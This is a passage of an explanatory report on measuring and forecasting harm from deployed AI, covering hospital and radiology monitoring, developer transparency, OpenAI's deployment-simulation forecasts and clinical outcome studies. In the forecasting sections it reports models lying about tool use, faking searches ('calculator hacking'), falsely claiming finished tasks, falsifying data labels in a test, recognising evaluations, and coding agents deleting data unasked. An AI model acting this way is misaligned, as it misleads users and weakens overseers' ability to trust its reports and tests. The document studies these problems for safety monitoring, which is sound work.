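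Two participants measured more than the AI's output. Both used surveys, which could go to patients and referring doctors as well as colleagues. One of them also tracked how quickly patients got their chest X-ray results and whether the tool moved the right people onto a lung-cancer pathway faster. Monitoring for bias was difficult because records often lacked details such as patients' ethnicity.

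Another participant pointed out that radiologists had no agreed definition of an "AI adverse event" and so no clear way to report one. For example, if the AI and the radiologist both missed a tumour, one hospital might record an AI failure, another a human error, and a third nothing. Hospitals would need a common rule before anyone could add up their reports.

### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues cover a wider range of organisations, but they collected views on monitoring rather than counting who does it. The views come from three online workshops that NIST held in April and May 2025. Of the first two, one had 33 experts from federal agencies and the other had 26 from universities, civil society and industry. The third had 157 people, including about 42 who worked for organisations that deploy or distribute AI and about 24 from computing and model-hosting companies. More than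 half were academic researchers, and people could choose several roles, so the remarks are not a sample of company practice. Rao and colleagues also reviewed 87 papers, all published by June 2025.

From this material they derived six categories of monitoring:

| Category | What an organisation measures | Invented example for the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of flags that reviewers uphold |
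| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Hours the tool was unavailable |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, and the quality of its output | How often reviewers overrule it |
| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Attempts to trick the tool into passing a false claim |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws, standards and policies | Share of flags with the required human review |
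| Large-scale impacts | System properties with wide effects on people | Features of the tool that lead certain groups to stop claiming |

An organisation could monitor in all six categories without counting harm. Even the last category is defined by properties of the system, and Rao and colleagues left measurements of society and the wider economy outside their scope. Workshop participants also had trouble with this category, asking how to "define impact" and how to tell whether some groups suffer more adverse events than others. The papers also raised the problem that a harm spread thinly over thousands of people may not be visible in any one person's case.

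Many participants were unsure where to begin. One said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and another asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline. Participants also lacked guidance on how to respond to an anomaly and did not always know who should fix the problem. An organisation in this position could collect data for months without having decided what level counts as abnormal or who must act when the system reaches it.

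Other barriers were practical. The correct answers needed to check a system's outputs often arrive late, cost too much or don't exist. Logs may be scattered across several companies' computers, and some contain personal data that the companies can't legally share. Pop-up surveys mostly get answers from unhappy users. One participant said it could take months to get approval for a study of how people use a system, even when the study was exempt from full ethical review.

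Participants also said that companies had little incentive to report incidents and that customers might not pay extra for monitoring. One complained about the lack of requirements or incentives for AI makers and deployers to worry about harm to people. Participants mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get. A chatbot company, for example, has response times in its own logs but may never hear from a user who followed bad medical advice.

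### Companies that develop AI models

Developers of general-purpose models are further from any harm than hospitals are, because other companies often build the products that people use. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose, found that developers don't know how their models are being used unless deployers monitor use, or hear about it from customers, and pass the information on (quoted in Rao and colleagues).

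Developers averaged 40 points out of 100 in the 2025 edition of the index, by Wan and colleagues, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers changed some of the criteria and scored companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. Developers disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and impact of their models after release. The scores measure openness, so a developer that monitored its models closely but published nothing would score badly.

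*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel et al., 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued when releasing models and 183 sources of post-release evaluations. It found that developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and had declined in areas such as bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and differences in performance between groups more thoroughly. But testing a model for biased answers measures its behaviour, not how many people received such answers or acted on them.

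Developers can also study conversations with their own products. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns in how people use its Claude models. Clio's developers caution that it can't tell for certain what a user intends, and that chat data doesn't directly show a system's full effects on society. If someone asks for help with a letter contesting a benefit decision, the chat contains the letter but doesn't show whether the payment resumed. Developers disclose even less about enforcement. One of the papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed found little information on how developers respond when users break their rules, or whether users can appeal.

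### Which measures are common

Sorting the reported measures by kind shows how seldom organisations mention harm:

| Kind of measure | Examples | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Naming an accountable person, holding audits, evaluating models | Very common: 97% of US hospitals with built-in predictive AI named someone accountable, and 79% reported some evaluation after implementation |
| System behaviour | Accuracy, bias, drift, agreement with a radiologist | Common: 82% of the same hospitals had checked accuracy for at least a few models |
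| Business results | Time saved, productivity, return on investment | The measures of value that the 27 health-care leaders cited most |
| Harm or benefit to people | Readmissions, deaths, delays in diagnosis | Uncommon: the 27 leaders cited clinical outcomes less often than efficiency, and one of the 16 radiologists described tracking patients' waiting times and care pathway |

The figures in the second row concern system behaviour, but they measure activity. They show that hospitals checked their models' accuracy, but not how accurate the models were. None of the surveys or interviews provides a rate of harm that could be compared with a forecast, or the share of organisations that have calculated such a rate.

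Self-reports can understate how much organisations measure, as well as overstate it. Hospitals have long recorded patient injuries, and some of those records must involve AI even if nobody labelled them that way. The association's survey would also miss a hospital department that compares outcomes before and after it installs a tool, unless the person filling in the form knew about the comparison.

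Overstatement is probably the bigger risk for the hospital figures. Evaluating a model on local data is good practice, so hospitals have a reason to say they do it, and they can say so on the form without giving a date, a method or a result. A single accuracy check three years ago could reasonably count as "post-implementation evaluation". Asking for the most recent error rate and the month staff calculated it would be a harder test, because a hospital could answer only if it had done the work.

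Non-response probably pushes the figures in the same direction. Huang and colleagues found that small hospitals, rural hospitals and those outside a health system were less likely to respond, and those that did respond monitored less than other respondents. Researchers correct for this by giving extra weight to the answers of hospitals similar to those that didn't respond. This adjusts for characteristics they can see, such as size and location, but not for a hospital skipping the survey because it had no monitoring to report.

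The radiologists may also have been more engaged than most, since Chow and colleagues chose people with a known interest in AI, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The interviewer worked for a radiology AI company at the time and already knew nine of the 16. Even so, most said they weren't monitoring, which is easier to admit in a confidential conversation than on a form completed in the hospital's name. Their answers don't contradict the hospital survey, also from 2024, because many of the radiologists were describing trials, while the hospitals were describing predictive models already in their records systems.

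## Turning a pre-deployment result into a forecast that can be checked

The simplest way to make a risk claim specific enough to check is to give a number. A forecast is a rate or direction of change that someone writes down before release and later checks against what happened. Pre-deployment test scores usually make poor forecasts, though developers may be tempted to use them that way because they already have many of them.

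### Why test scores predict little about use

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, reports that 17.8% of GPT-5.5's replies to a set of difficult prompts broke the company's policy on harassment. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of replies would do so in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, roughly 300 times less. Both figures can be right, because OpenAI built the difficult set from conversations that its existing models had handled badly. The company warns that error rates on this set are "not representative of average production traffic", meaning real use.

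The gap matters more because the two rates often don't rise and fall together. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared them for several OpenAI models. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the failure rate on difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. On extremism, none of the models failed any difficult prompts, yet the rate in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

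Tests are also limited to behaviour that somebody thought of in advance. GPT-5.1, for example, developed a habit of using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this "calculator hacking", and OpenAI was not tracking it at the time.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently, a problem called evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classed at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The tests were often recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

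Good test results are hard to interpret when a model can tell it is being tested, because it may behave differently as a result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, references to being tested appeared in Astra's written reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was set to reason. Apollo also had only three days for testing. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

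### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried to reduce all three problems with a method they call deployment simulation. They replay real conversations with the model that is about to replace the current one. The steps are:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
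2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close to real use as possible.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, then freeze a grader for each one. A grader is an AI model that labels replies as showing or not showing a behaviour. Here it was GPT-5 Thinking with fixed instructions.
5. Record the share of replies that each grader flags. This is the forecast.
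6. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked the old model for a statistic, got one, and then asked for the source. The researchers keep the conversation through that second question and have the new model answer it. If the new model claims to have found a source that its search never returned, the grader should flag the reply. If it flags 20 such replies in 100,000, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.

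The new model writes only one reply in each conversation, so the simulation leaves out how users would respond to that reply. In early experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### What the forecasts got right

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5 was the starting point, so the researchers made forecasts for the three later models. They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of content that OpenAI restricts, such as harassment, and most of the other nine involved misleading the user, for instance by falsely claiming to have finished a task.

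For nine of the content behaviours, they could compare the simulation with OpenAI's older test, the set of difficult prompts. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common:

| Comparisons included | Simulation | Difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nine comparable behaviours, rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
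| The same nine, GPT-5.4 only, rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| The same nine, all changes | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |
| All 20 behaviours, rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 84% | Not available |

The simulation did better in every comparison, but the first row overstates its advantage. Three of the older test's six misses were on extremism, where that test recorded no failures for any model and so predicted no change. The 1.5-fold threshold also depends on hindsight, because nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. There is still a case for using the threshold, because a developer can tolerate a wrong prediction about a very small change, such as the fall in the rate of self-harm content from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

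OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and observed rates on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be perfect. This covers 60 forecasts, 20 behaviours for each of three models. The median error was 1.5-fold. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of either 15 or about 6.7.

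A correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds, because some of these behaviours are more than 100 times as common as others, and those differences mostly persist from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation, compared with about 0.87 for assuming that every behaviour would be as common as it was with GPT-5.2.

### Where the forecasts failed

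Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues publicly registered the prediction that their simulation would beat this "same rate as last time" assumption. The results did not support the prediction. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as evidence of an advantage).

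The score measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were correct. For a forecast rate *p* and a grader that flags *K* of *N* replies, it is −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*, and lower is better. For errors of the same proportion, this score penalises those on common behaviours more than those on rare ones. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 replies:

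| Behaviour | Observed with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted a threefold rise in "lying about tools" that using the previous rate as the forecast would have missed, but its errors on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed that gain. It was closer than the previous rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less.

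The forecast for calculator hacking had the largest error. It implied that the behaviour would become much rarer, but the rate more than tripled and ended up 21 times higher than predicted. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. Calculator hacking is also their main evidence that the search for new misbehaviour works, since searching simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have found it before release, though they ran that search afterwards. They know of no other significant new misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so the method has passed only one such test.

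The researchers registered their main GPT-5.4 forecasts on 20 April 2026, after the model's release. They had registered a first set on 6 March, before release, and then made the simulation more realistic after release. They did not look at the results until 21 April, so they could not have adjusted either set to fit. But anyone deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts, which did not significantly beat forecasts based on the previous rates (p = 0.64) or on difficult prompts (p = 0.13).

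After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes in their figures. They had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous rate look like a worse predictor than it was. Correcting this changed the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66. The other correction improved the estimates from the difficult prompts. The simulation still beat those estimates (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the results.

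### Where the errors came from

Such a forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people talk to the new model about different things. To separate these two sources of error, Williams and colleagues first replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the rates seen in real use, so any gap came mainly from the environment. They then used GPT-5.4 to replay both its own conversations and GPT-5.2's. The difference between those two results came from the conversations.

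The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without the error it introduced, the worst forecast would have been off by about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search today may not return what it returned in March.

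A developer can measure the environment error before release by replaying the current model on its own conversations. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 for its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and the median error was 1.2-fold for restricted content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also predicted changes by comparing a simulation of each model, so that errors common to both simulations would largely cancel.

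Williams and colleagues also found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation. Sampling only the most recent conversations might have improved the forecasts.

The forecasts also apply to only some uses of OpenAI's models. The researchers left out business accounts, other companies' products built on the models, and the coding tool Codex. They also excluded OpenAI employees, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A hospital that builds GPT-5.4 into its own software can't assume that these rates will apply to its patients.

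### Forecasting what coding agents will do

Coding agent sessions are harder to replay than chats. An agent may issue hundreds of commands, and their results depend on files and online services that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the developer is trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second AI model simulate the responses to the agent's commands, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. To test for realism, they showed a judge model the real and simulated versions of the same session. At first, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code from the time of the session, a database of past responses and read-only access to online services. The figure rose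 to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI has used this method on its own staff's coding work. It predicted that serious misbehaviour would be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. "Serious" means actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When OpenAI monitored employees' real use of the model, it found increases of similar size. The test was somewhat easier than for a wholly new model, because some of the replayed sessions came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

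For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as serious, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But the models' awareness of being evaluated may have affected this result. Astra's reasoning showed signs of this awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The earlier ChatGPT study found almost no gap between simulated and real conversations. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones.

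The original coding sessions came from several models, so Astra may be just as suspicious in real use. One reply to a forum summary of the study, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, mentions tool errors and unexpectedly edited files as triggers for suspicion in both real and simulated use. OpenAI also repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model showed awareness of being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This check can't remove cases in which a model suspected a test without writing so.

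### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can't repeat this work with ChatGPT's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute called WildChat, a set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users had agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer OpenAI models and graded the replies for 19 behaviours.

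For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the resulting forecasts were within about threefold of the real rates on average. Across all five models, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of forecasts were within about elevenfold of the real rate. Testing with WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in real use. In a comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

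For six behaviours linked to agentic work, such as misreporting finished tasks and lying about tools, the forecast errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. This is unsurprising, since WildChat consists mostly of short chats. About 67% of those in the sample had no more than two user messages.

Outside researchers also can't usually see a model's full reasoning, and that reasoning helps graders recognise deception. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error on the misalignment behaviours rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

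Outsiders can use WildChat, a public set of ChatGPT conversations, to make a forecast, but they can't check it without the rates from real use. Sheahan and Carroll could check theirs because they work at OpenAI and had those rates. They also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four developers, with an OpenAI model as the judge, but had no rates from real use to test that ranking against. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to check such forecasts against their own data, partly because conversations from ChatGPT users may give better forecasts for OpenAI's models than for other companies' models.

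### Flagged replies are not harmed people

Even a perfect forecast of this kind predicts only the system's behaviour, because the simulation ends after one reply, before the user has acted on it. GPT-5.4's rate for encouraging emotional reliance was 32.1 per 100,000 replies, but this doesn't show how many people became dependent on the chatbot, or whether the flagged replies went to thousands of users or to a few heavy users.

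OpenAI says its GPT-5.5 estimates cover the model alone. It expects lower rates of flagged replies in real use, because other safeguards block some of them before they reach users.

A match between forecast and result doesn't prove that the rate is correct, either. If the grader misses half of all cases both before and after release, the two figures can agree even though both are half the true rate. The method also can't detect very rare behaviour. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and some of the worst failures may be rarer than that.

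### A template for a checkable forecast

OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.5 shows how a published forecast can become impossible to check. The company released its estimates with the model in April 2026. By July, it had changed the simulation so much that it said it could no longer fairly compare those estimates with GPT-5.5's real rates. It said it would make such checks a priority for future system cards.

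The harassment forecasts show how much the procedure can matter. In April, OpenAI predicted about 56 violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5, and in July it predicted 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of this fall must have come from the way OpenAI measured it, because when OpenAI simulated both models in the same way, it found no significant change in harassment.

A forecast needs at least six entries to avoid this kind of confusion. The table fills them in for calculator hacking and for the invented benefits office, whose tool flags suspicious claims:

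| Entry | Calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 | Invented benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched | The tool flags a claim that is in fact correct |
| Population | Replies in ChatGPT, without business, coding and the other excluded traffic | All new claims, whether online, by phone or on paper |
| Rate | 1.7 per 100,000 replies | 200 per 100,000 claims |
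| Interval | None registered | 130 to 300 per 100,000 claims |
| Date | Registered 6 March 2026, revised 20 April; covers days 7 to 21 after release | Written 1 December 2026; covers claims made in 2027 |
| Measuring procedure | A GPT-5 Thinking grader with fixed instructions reads the last reply and the model's reasoning | Two reviewers check every flagged claim against written rules that stay the same all year |

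The interval is the range the forecaster expects the real rate to fall in. OpenAI's researchers registered a single number for each forecast, with no range, so readers have to decide how large an error counts as a failure. The benefits office could get an interval by running its current tool on last year's claims and comparing the result with what the tool did that year. If the two differ by a factor of 1.5, a forecast of 200 should come with a range of roughly 130 to 300. A change in the kinds of claims people make would justify a wider range.

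The office should also record last year's rate, because a forecast is useful only if it is more accurate than assuming the rate will stay the same. If the office improves the measuring procedure during the year, it should keep running the old one until it has checked the forecast. It should also decide in advance what it will do if the real rate falls outside the forecast range.

The same six entries would work for forecasting a harm, such as an eligible claimant going without a payment for more than a week. But running old claims through the tool can't show how often this would happen, because the wait depends on how quickly staff review the flags. The office would have to estimate the rate from a pilot on live claims.

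## Choosing the outcome and the comparison

To check a forecast of harm, an organisation has to choose which outcome to count and what to compare it with. Tracking accuracy is no substitute, because a model can become more accurate while the people it affects do worse. US hospitals report checking their predictive models for accuracy more often than for anything else.

### How a harmful model can look more accurate

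*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital wants to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped most.

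Hospitals usually judge such a model by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC measures how well the model ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who survived got a better score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose that half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. When the hospital treats everyone, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive. After the hospital stops treating the fast group, only 20% of that group survive:

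| Per 100 patients | Before the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow tumours | 30 survive, 20 die | 30 survive, 20 die |
| Fast tumours | 20 survive, 30 die | 10 survive, 40 die |
| All patients | 50 survive | 40 survive |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

With only two groups, the AUC is ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2, where *a* is the share of survivors who had slow tumours and *b* is the same share among those who died. Before the model is used, *a* is 30/50 and *b* is 20/50, which gives 0.60. Once it is in use, *a* is 30/40 and *b* is 20/60, which gives 0.71. Deaths rise from 50 to 60 in every 100 people, but anyone who watches only the AUC will conclude that the model works better in use than it did in testing.

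The model predicted that patients with fast tumours would do badly, and the hospital made this truer by acting on it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. They prove that it can happen under three assumptions:

- Before the model, doctors treated either everyone or no one.
- With the model, they treat one group and not the other.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

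Their proof also covers only the simplest kind of model, which sorts patients into two groups by a single feature. In this setting, only one group's treatment changes, so any change in the AUC must come from that group's results. Someone who knows how doctors treated patients before can then work out whether the model did harm:

| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
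|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a bad predicted outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a bad predicted outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |

A rising AUC is a bad sign in half of the rows. This is true however accurate the model was on past cases, so a good score before release doesn't rule out the problem.

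Real hospitals rarely meet these assumptions, because doctors usually treat some patients and not others before a model arrives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using the table only to review models that hospitals have already deployed without a proper evaluation. In their simulations, harm occurred alongside AUC gains of more than 0.1, even without unusually strong treatment effects. But the simulations used artificial data, so they can't show how many models in use are harmful in this way. Researchers could look for such models in small-cell lung cancer care, where doctors use prognostic scores to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment they expect to be futile.

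### How a helpful model can look less accurate

The opposite mistake is to withdraw a model that works. Suppose a model sorts patients into two equal groups by their risk of a heart attack. Without treatment, 40% of the high-risk group and 20% of the low-risk group have a heart attack. Doctors then start giving the high-risk group a preventive drug, and that group's rate falls to 20%. Across both groups, heart attacks drop from 30 to 20 per 100 patients. The model's AUC drops from 0.62 to 0.50, the same as guessing, because both groups now have the same heart attack rate.

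Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a published hospital model. They changed the patient records as if doctors had acted on its warnings and prevented some of the predicted harm. The model's measured accuracy fell further when the simulated doctors acted more often or their treatment worked better, although the model did not change.

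They propose a correction. For the share of warnings that would have been right if nobody had acted on them, it is:

corrected share = *P*(harm | warning) − *CE* / *P*(warning)

Here *CE* is the model's effect on the overall rate of harm. In the heart example, 20% of the patients with a warning still have a heart attack, the model lowers the overall rate by 10 percentage points, and half of all patients get a warning. The corrected share is 20% + 10%/50% = 40%, the high-risk group's true rate without treatment.

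However, the hospital must already know *CE*. Ansari and colleagues calculate it from the treatment's effect and the change in how many people receive the treatment. This requires an estimate of the treatment's effect that isn't distorted by hidden differences between patients. Their method also works only for yes-or-no outcomes and for models that make one prediction per patient.

Calibration, another common measure, is more informative here. A model is calibrated if its predicted rates match the real ones, so that 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. The radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast tumours, but only 20% survived, so a calibration check would have detected the change. It would also have flagged the helpful heart model, which predicted heart attacks in 40% of high-risk patients when only 20% had one.

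Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model was calibrated on past data and stays calibrated once doctors act on it, either the doctors treat each group as before or the change in treatment has no effect on outcomes. A hospital should therefore expect a useful model to lose some calibration, and should check whether patients are doing better or worse than predicted. Simply retraining the model would hide the problem. A retrained radiotherapy model would correctly predict 20% survival for fast tumours, which would seem to give the hospital an even stronger reason not to treat them.

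A model can also avoid this problem by predicting what would happen to a patient under a specific treatment, as *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) recommends. The radiotherapy model would then give two survival estimates, one with treatment and one without. The hospital couldn't build this model from its own records, which include no untreated patients. It would need data from a trial or from other hospitals.

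### Outcomes that are missing or late

Some outcomes are visible only for the people whom a system favoured. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, and the bank lends to the 600 with the best scores. Thirty of them default, a rate of 5%. Of the 400 people the bank refused, 200 might have repaid, or 380. The bank's records would be the same in both cases, because the people it refused had no loan to repay. The bank could estimate this number by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, if it is willing to bear the losses.

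The benefits office has the reverse problem. Its staff review only the claims that the tool flags, so they never discover the bad claims it misses. They could estimate how many it misses by also reviewing a random sample of unflagged claims.

In medicine, the recorded outcome can depend on the treatment. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and many US hospitals use a model from the records company Epic Systems to predict it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model's second version in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They counted patients as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and given antibiotics. If the staff and the model both missed a case, the study counted the patient as not having sepsis and the model as correct.

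An alert may also prompt a doctor to order the culture and the antibiotics. The patient is then more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, which makes the alert look right. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. But they found that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small.

Other outcomes take months or years to appear. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests watching an earlier event in the meantime. If a model predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days, for example, the hospital can check how well it predicts survival for five days and get a warning more than three weeks sooner. Such an early measure is a proxy, so it can improve even if the outcome that matters does not.

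### Five comparisons, from strongest to weakest

Once an organisation has chosen an outcome, it needs to estimate what would have happened without the system. The table ranks five ways for the benefits office to do this by how well they show whether the tool caused a change:

| Comparison | What the office would do | What could still mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Draw lots to decide which staff get the tool | Too few harms to show a difference; staff with the tool may pass on what they learn |
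| Staggered rollout | Start the tool at different branches on different dates, and compare them with branches still waiting | The first branches may differ from the rest, unless the order is random |
| Silent running | Let the tool score claims without showing anyone the scores | Nobody acts on the scores, so the office can't see the effect on claimants |
| Before-and-after | Compare wrongly stopped payments this year and last year | Anything else that changed between the two years |
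| None | Count wrongly stopped payments with the tool in use | The count may be better or worse than it would have been without the tool |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole groups at random instead of individuals. In their version, some doctors or nurses get the model and others don't, and the researchers compare their patients' outcomes. Assigning each patient separately would be less reliable, because what a doctor learns from the model with one patient can affect how they treat patients assigned to care without it.

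Silent running is the best of the five for measuring a model's accuracy, because nobody can act on a prediction and change the outcome. It ranks third here because it shows only what the tool would have flagged.

A trial isn't always possible. An organisation may already depend on a tool, and Ansari and colleagues warn that once a tool is part of standard care, withholding it from randomly chosen patients raises ethical concerns. The best time for a trial is therefore before everyone has the tool. Some comparisons, such as those between robotaxis and human drivers on the same roads, don't fit the ranking neatly.

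### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested AI in breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms (breast X-rays). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI determined whether a mammogram needed one radiologist or two, and helped them spot cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI-supported approach cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44% and found 29% more cancers.

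Finding more cancers doesn't show that women are better off, because some of the extra cancers might never have made anyone ill. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which screening does not detect and which come to light before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

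| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI improved the error rate, with a statistically significant rise in sensitivity (p = 0.031). Its effect on the patient outcome was unclear, because the rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. A news report by the cancer information service ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, nevertheless states that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%.

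The trial achieved its main aim of showing that AI was not much worse. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, and the top of the interval was just inside that limit. This is a reasonable standard for a tool that saves so much work, but meeting it does not show that AI prevents cancers.

The published rates work out to roughly 340 cancers found by screening with AI and 260 without it, among about 53,000 women in each group. That is a difference of about 80, while the number of interval cancers differed by only about 11. Later screening would probably have found many of the other extra cancers, so finding them early may still have helped. Finding out how much would take a longer study with deaths as the outcome.

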